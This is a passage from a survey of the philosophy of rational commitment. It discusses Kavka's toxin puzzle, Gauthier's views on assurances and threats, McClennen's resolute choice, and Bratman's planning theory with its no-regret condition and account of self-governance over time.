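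MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a prisoner's dilemma with the same difficulty. One player will make it 80 per cent likely that he cooperates first if the other makes it certain that she will cooperate second. MacIntosh says that this apparent exchange of assurances has the structure of a threat, because if he defects, her commitment leaves her worse off than if she had never made it.

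A resolute farmer might act differently after bad luck, though this is an inference from McClennen's general account. In his 1990 version, she adopts the plan that is best at the outset and reconsiders only if she learns something new. She had already allowed for bad luck when she calculated the 6.4, so she would presumably help and accept the 0. McClennen later required that she be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts, which suggests that she would not help. The philosopher Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* that the defence is that planning saves resources the agent values at both times. After bad luck the plan has left her 5 worse off, so she would find it hard to defend, and McClennen would probably agree with Gauthier.

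### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier argues that carrying out some threats, and keeping some risky promises, can still be rational as part of a general policy. Suppose a firm gains 10 whenever its policy of retaliating deters a competitor from cutting prices, and loses 30 whenever it has to retaliate. After eight successes and one failure, retaliating leaves the firm 50 better off than if it had never had the policy. The managers should then retaliate, even though this particular threat has only cost them money.

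For this to work, the policy must cover making threats as well as carrying them out. Otherwise the managers could compare retaliating with never having made this one threat, and the threat would fail the test. A person's reason to carry out a failed threat therefore depends on whether she made it on its own or as part of a policy, even if the threat and what she would lose by carrying it out are the same in both cases. Gauthier also suspects that threats would be useless among fully rational people, who might adopt a policy of resisting them.

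A policy cannot justify what Gauthier calls an *apocalyptic* threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. If retaliating cost the firm 100 instead of 30, the firm would end up 20 worse off than with no policy, and the managers should not retaliate. In general, if an agent would lose more by carrying out a threat than she could gain from the whole policy, she won't carry it out if she is rational, and she cannot sincerely make it. This holds even if the threat was very likely to succeed. Gauthier accepts that he had failed to recognise this limit on rational deterrence.

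In the last section of the article, Gauthier concedes that his own theory does not always serve the agent's aim. A sincere apocalyptic threat might save her from serious misfortune, but she cannot make one. An unconditional promise might benefit her greatly, but she cannot give it if she knows that bad luck could make it foolish to keep. Going back to his 1984 view would not solve the problem, because she would then have to carry out a threat that she could see was ruining her. Because her expectations change over time, he thinks no theory can make her choices look best from every point in her life. This weakens his case against straightforward maximization, which he had criticised for defeating the agent's own aim, though he can still say that his theory defeats it less often.

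### Gauthier's papers of 1997 and 1998

In *Resolute Choice and Rational Deliberation: A Critique and a Defense* (1997), Gauthier objects to treating one person at different times as if she were several people. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, quotes a passage in which Gauthier argues that a rational agent has no interest in concerns she once had but has since given up. She may be glad she had them, but giving them weight in deciding what to do now would make no sense to her. This counts against any defence of resoluteness on which a later self should defer to an earlier one.

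The defence, as Levy summarises it, is much like McClennen's point about Ulysses that a resolute planner avoids the losses that come with binding herself. The criticism does not obviously affect the toxin case, because the recipient still values the million dollars in the afternoon as much as she did at midnight.

In *Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle* (1998), Gauthier still holds that the recipient should drink. Levy lists the paper among the defences of drinking and cites its claim that intending to drink and drinking is better than not intending to drink. But Gauthier adds that although the recipient would benefit from believing she has reason to drink, this does not show that the belief is true. She needs an argument that drinking really is rational.

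### Can a rational commitment require an irrational act?

Levy thinks that no such argument succeeds. He grants that it is rational to intend to drink, and that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course than doing neither. But it does not follow that drinking is better than not drinking. He also considers a third course, in which the recipient intends to drink and changes her mind once she has been paid. Gauthier answers, as Kavka did, that nobody can plan this. This answer does not meet Levy's main objection, because that objection concerns only the choice she faces in the afternoon.

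Gauthier replies that the agent should compare the whole courses of action to which drinking and not drinking belong, rather than the two acts in isolation, because people who deliberate this way do better over their lives. Levy answers that a course can be worth following even if one of its parts is irrational. He adds that if Gauthier judges courses by comparing their outcomes, Gauthier should judge acts the same way unless he can give a reason not to. Gauthier does give a reason in the 1994 article, where he argues that judging each act separately defeats the agent's own aim. The disagreement is then about whether defeating that aim is a fault in a theory of rationality.

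Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it is not. Circumstances can reward irrationality, and a theory is not mistaken for allowing that they can. He also rejects Gauthier's argument against the philosopher David Lewis that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. In Parfit's view, the policy succeeds because of the agent's intention or disposition, and the acts, such as drinking the toxin, are unwelcome side effects.

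Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide their dispositions. One has a bomb and makes threats to enslave the other. She protects herself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for her to ignore him and die. He later held that she should act on a disposition only while she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Since acting on this one would now kill her, she may give him the coconut.

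Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition has already saved her life once. Acquiring it therefore made her life go better, even if she dies now. A rescue party has also landed, and if she hands over the coconut she will soon be free. Gauthier's revised view still implies that she should refuse and die.

Parfit was replying to a different paper by Gauthier, on dispositions, but the 1994 test seems to give the same result if she has adopted a policy of ignoring threats. If she keeps to the policy, she lives longer than she would have without it, so the policy passes. She might have made an exception for disastrous threats, but Parfit quotes Gauthier's remark that any exception could have made the disposition less useful in advance.

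Gauthier could instead hold that a disposition justifies an act only if having it still benefits the agent at the time of the act. The woman on the island could then hand over the coconut. But as Parfit points out, being trustworthy benefits people when they make agreements, and often no longer does when they have to keep them. The farmer bound for Florida gains nothing more from being trustworthy once her neighbour has brought in her crops, so she could leave without helping him.

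MacIntosh raises a similar difficulty, which he calls the reversion problem, against both of Gauthier's theories. Once others have responded to an agent's disposition to cooperate, she would do better to go back to maximizing. He argues that the theories therefore endorse the same acts as straightforward maximization. His solution is for her to change her aims before she commits herself, so that she cares more about keeping her promise than about what she originally wanted.

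## Bratman's account of when an intention should be kept

Gauthier and McClennen argued mainly from cases in which a person benefits from committing herself. Bratman began with ordinary plans, such as a plan to fly home on Sunday, and asked why people make them instead of waiting to see what looks best on the day. One reason is that deliberation takes time and attention, which people often have little of when they have to act. The other is that they need to coordinate their actions with other people and with their own later actions. A traveller who has settled on the Sunday flight can ask her husband to meet her and arrange to see a friend first. This works only if she can predict what she will do, and Bratman points out that people must make such predictions with a limited understanding of how their own minds work.

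### What a plan requires

Plans are usually incomplete at first. A traveller may know that she will fly on Sunday evening but not have decided how to get to the airport. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman uses a similar example to explain what planning requires. Her plans must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and she must work out the means in time to carry them out. She must also resist reconsidering them, because if she reconsiders a plan every hour, it saves her no effort and nobody else can rely on it.

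These demands shape her later thinking. She has to find a way to reach the airport, but she can't take the afternoon limousine, because she will be with her friend then. A taxi and a bus would both fit her plans, so she chooses between them on speed and cost.

The plan narrows her options but gives her no further reason to fly. If intentions added such reasons, people could make a foolish act reasonable just by intending it, a problem known as *bootstrapping*. So the recipient of the billionaire's offer cannot cite her intention as a reason to drink the toxin.

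### The price of a theatre ticket

Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. When she arrives, she finds that tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford one. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given one's present beliefs. On that view, she has no general reason to keep to her decision once her beliefs have changed.

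Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and could upset any plans she has made around the theatre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concert would now be worth $5 more to her than the play, but that thinking it over and rearranging supper with a friend would be as bad for her as losing $8. She does better to go in, although someone who arrived with no plans for the evening would choose the concert.

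A person can't do this calculation every time something changes, because the calculation takes up the time she is trying to save. People mostly rely on habits that determine, without deliberation, when they reconsider. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run. He counts their effects on coordination as well as the effort they save. Friends are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely changes her mind, and an author can more easily justify early sacrifices for a book if she knows she won't drop it at the first excuse.

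Bratman therefore takes a *two-tier view*, judging habits by their consequences and single acts by whether good habits support them. If the theatregoer formed her intention reasonably, and a reasonable habit keeps her from reconsidering it, it is reasonable for her to buy the ticket. This can be true even if reconsidering would have been worth the trouble, since no habit works perfectly.

### Why the habit does not extend to the toxin

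McClennen thought that this argument should lead Bratman to endorse drinking the toxin. In McClennen's version of the puzzle, the billionaire's machine also tests whether the recipient can carry out her intention, which rules out anyone who would change her mind in the morning. McClennen argued that since Bratman counts the benefits of coordinating with one's future self, he should also approve of a habit of not reconsidering, which would win her the million.

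Bratman agrees that people should not normally reconsider when nothing has changed. But the recipient's reasons for forming the intention were never reasons for drinking. When the afternoon comes, she can see at once that she would be better off from then on if she didn't drink the toxin, and a moment's thought is far less trouble than a day's illness. By contrast, it is not obvious to the theatregoer that reconsidering would be worthwhile.

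A habit of never reconsidering might still have better consequences overall. Bratman's reason for rejecting it comes from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's criticism of rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow the moral rules with the best consequences. Suppose the best rule requires people to keep their promises, but breaking a promise made to a dying man on a desert island would do more good. Smart calls keeping the promise just because of the rule "superstitious rule-worship". Someone who accepts the rule only for its consequences has no good reason to follow it when she sees that doing so will make things worse. Bratman thinks a person who drank the toxin out of a profitable habit would be worshipping the habit in the same way.

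In his 1987 book, where he first discussed the toxin, Bratman more or less assumed that any reasonable habit would require people to reconsider whenever doing so was obviously worthwhile. McClennen's argument put this in doubt, because someone whose habit lacked this requirement could win a million dollars. In 1992 Bratman therefore limited the two-tier view. He held that if it is obvious to someone that reconsidering is worthwhile, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she must reconsider, regardless of her habits.

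Bratman calls McClennen's view *unrestricted* because it has no such limit. He conjectures that it may suit the design of artificial planners, since a designer can choose the strategies that work best overall. McClennen denied that he had argued for the unrestricted view, and saw nothing in Bratman's account of planning that ruled out his own.

The restriction does not settle the dispute about the toxin. Abandoning the plan is obviously better only if she judges her options that afternoon by what can still happen, as the requirement of separability demands, and McClennen rejects that requirement. Bratman supports it with his argument about habit-worship, in which he asks whether she could explain to herself, with the vial in her hand, why she was about to drink.

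### The no-regret condition

The 1992 argument offers little help to people who face temptation. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes Ann, who likes to read after dinner but cannot concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers to have one beer and read her book. After the first beer she briefly prefers a second, as she knew she would. Most people think she should keep to her plan, even though it may seem obvious to her at that moment that she should drop it.

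A sophisticated Ann cannot form the plan, because she plans around what she will prefer when the second beer arrives. A resolute Ann forms the plan and keeps it, since she has learned nothing new. But by the same rule, she would drink the toxin. In a passage quoted in Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman objects that resolution does not account for the fact that "as agents we are temporally and causally located". By the afternoon, the recipient controls only whether she will be ill. In the lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) expresses the worry by comparing a resolute person to a machine locked into its plan.

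Bratman therefore adds a test for someone who is tempted to drop a plan although nothing unexpected has happened. It has two halves:

1. If she keeps to the plan, she will be glad at its end that she did.
2. If she drops the plan, she will wish at its end that she had kept to it.

If both are true, then other things being equal she should keep to the plan, even though she would now prefer to drop it.

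In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) applies this to a person who works after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. A second glass would spoil her evening's work, but at the table she often values having one "just this once". She will later regret drinking it or be glad she refused, so on this account she should keep to the policy.

Bratman thinks later regret matters to a present decision because people who plan normally identify with how they will see things in the future. He still thinks that a present preference usually overrides an earlier policy, and that ignoring the preference would usually be "policy worship". But if the person can see that they will regret acting on the preference, it loses its authority to override the policy.

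The intention to drink the toxin fails both halves of the test. If the recipient drinks, she will be ill and wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, she will have nothing to regret, so she should not drink. By the linking principle, she then cannot rationally intend at midnight to drink, so Bratman's planner goes without the million, as a straightforward maximizer does. Alberts instead reads Bratman as holding that she should form the intention and abandon it once she has been paid. But the linking principle rules this out, because she would foresee at midnight that she should abandon the intention.

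### The returned favour and the failed threat

Gauthier's farmer seems to be in the same position as the toxin recipient. Once her neighbour has brought in her crops, she will not regret leaving for Florida without helping him. The no-regret condition alone gives her no reason to stay, so she could not sincerely have offered to help. This is an inference from the condition, and a promise could change it. Bratman sets aside cases that involve promises when he says that someone who deliberates afresh should consider only what will happen from then on.

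Gauthier and Bratman reach different answers because they make different comparisons. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2022) quotes a passage in which Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with never having made one, and keeping the farmer's commitment passes that test. Bratman asks how the farmer will feel about keeping the commitment instead of dropping it now, and by now she has her harvest whatever she does.

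When a threat fails, Gauthier's and Bratman's comparisons lead to the same act. The farmer's threat to let the shared lane deteriorate does not pass Gauthier's test, and she would also regret carrying it out, so both philosophers would have her go on maintaining the lane.

### Yuri and the lecturer

Holton doubts that people need to satisfy the no-regret condition before they should keep a commitment. In one example, Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with. All three agree that he should settle on one. The condition requires that he would not regret keeping his commitment and would regret abandoning it. If he is contented by nature, he will not regret abandoning either woman. If he is discontented, he will regret staying with either. He therefore fails the condition in both cases, even though he plainly ought to keep his commitment.

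Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, objects with the opposite kind of case, an intention that satisfies the condition but that he thinks nobody could form. Suppose the toxin recipient has to give an important lecture tomorrow afternoon, and a serious objection to her argument has just occurred to her. If she thinks about the toxin again before noon, when she is due to drink it, the distraction will do her more harm than the illness, which will not begin until that night. She therefore reasonably expects not to reconsider.

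If she drinks, she will not regret it, because she will have kept her mind on the lecture. If she doesn't drink, she will regret having reconsidered. Both halves of the condition are satisfied, so it seems to allow her to intend at midnight to drink. Hinchman says she still can't, because she expects to be reasonable in not thinking about the toxin again but does not expect to be reasonable in drinking it.

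He makes the point clearer by adding a second billionaire, who will pay her another million if she keeps the intention until noon without reconsidering. She now faces two toxin puzzles, one about forming the intention and one about keeping it. Each million rewards her for intending to drink the toxin, but neither gives her a reason to drink it.

The case is less decisive than it looks. Hinchman had earlier defended the opposite verdict, and Bratman's treatment of the theatre ticket gives that view some support, since the lecturer would lose more by reconsidering than she could gain. Bratman could also reply that the condition is meant for someone who is already asking herself whether to go on. By the time the lecturer asks that, she has been distracted anyway and drinking would only make her ill, so the first half of the condition fails. This reply leaves open whether she can form the intention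 at midnight because she expects never to ask.

Hinchman proposes to keep the condition but change what the regret is about. Someone who carries out an intention without rethinking it trusts the earlier self who formed it, and the condition now concerns whether she will regret that trust, a feeling he calls *trust regret*. The wine drinker will not feel it, because her wish for a second glass soon passes, but the lecturer will, because she can find no reason to have drunk the toxin whether she thinks about it before or after noon.

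### Governing oneself over time

Bratman at first defended the no-regret condition on the grounds that planners need stable intentions. Hinchman (2017) describes in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* how Bratman later connected it with a broader question about which of a person's attitudes represent her own standpoint. In his 2005 essay, Bratman argues that the one-glass policy has a better claim to represent it than the wish for a second glass, because the policy organises her thought and action over many evenings, whereas the wish affects only this one.

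Hinchman objects that this explains things in the wrong order. In his view, an account of stable intentions should explain how a person can claim authority over her later self before considering whether that authority is genuine.

Bratman came to doubt his own argument for a different reason, that it would not cover enough cases of willpower. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) offers a new argument. A person governs herself at a given moment if she acts from a coherent standpoint, made up of her plans, her policies and what matters to her. To govern herself over a longer period, she must do this at each moment in that period, and her plans must connect those moments. Ulysses tied to the mast successfully manages his future conduct, but he does not govern himself while the ropes hold him.

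Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in wartime France shows what the connection adds. The man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he finds that he cannot rank the two values. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and leaves. Each choice expresses something he values, so he governs himself both times. But he governs himself less over the whole period than if he had kept to his first decision. The same point could help with Yuri's case, since he breaks the connection each time he changes his vows, though his view of the two women also changes with the company he is in.

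Bratman compares this connection to the way people act together. Builders of different generations can work on one cathedral, with later builders continuing the plans of earlier ones, and a person who carries out her earlier plan acts "together" with her earlier self. He distinguishes this from McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. In a bargain, each party can respond if the other fails to deliver, but the self who made the plan cannot respond because she is gone by the time the later self keeps or breaks it.

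He then suggests that planners normally care about governing themselves over time. At dinner, this concern can shift the wine drinker's standpoint back towards one glass, so she can refuse the second without acting against her own judgement. Other concerns sometimes outweigh this one, and she may then drop her plan.

The same concern might seem to favour drinking the toxin, since that too would carry out an earlier plan. Bratman considers replying that the recipient cares more about not being ill, but he sees no principled reason why the concern should sometimes outweigh the desire for a second glass of wine but never the desire to avoid illness. He instead appeals again to later regret, because a plan commonly extends to the time when the person looks back on what she did. The wine drinker who refuses a second glass carries out her earlier plan and will not regret it, whereas the recipient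 who drinks the toxin carries out her midnight plan but will later regret it.

A resolute recipient might deny that she will regret drinking the toxin. She looks back on the whole plan, which brought her a million dollars and a day's illness, and she believes that only someone who was going to drink could have been paid. Bratman asks her to look back only on the afternoon's decision, when the money was already settled. Whether she regrets that decision probably depends on whether she thinks it was rational, so her regret does little to show whether it was.

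In 2013 Bratman used self-governance to adjust the theory in Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten*. He argued that self-governance helps explain how a way of deliberating can reinforce itself once someone has accepted it. This might give Gauthier's farmer a reason to stay that does not depend on what her neighbour can still do for her, the kind of reason Parfit and MacIntosh found missing. On Bratman's 2017 account, though, that reason would not be enough if she would later regret the work once in Florida.
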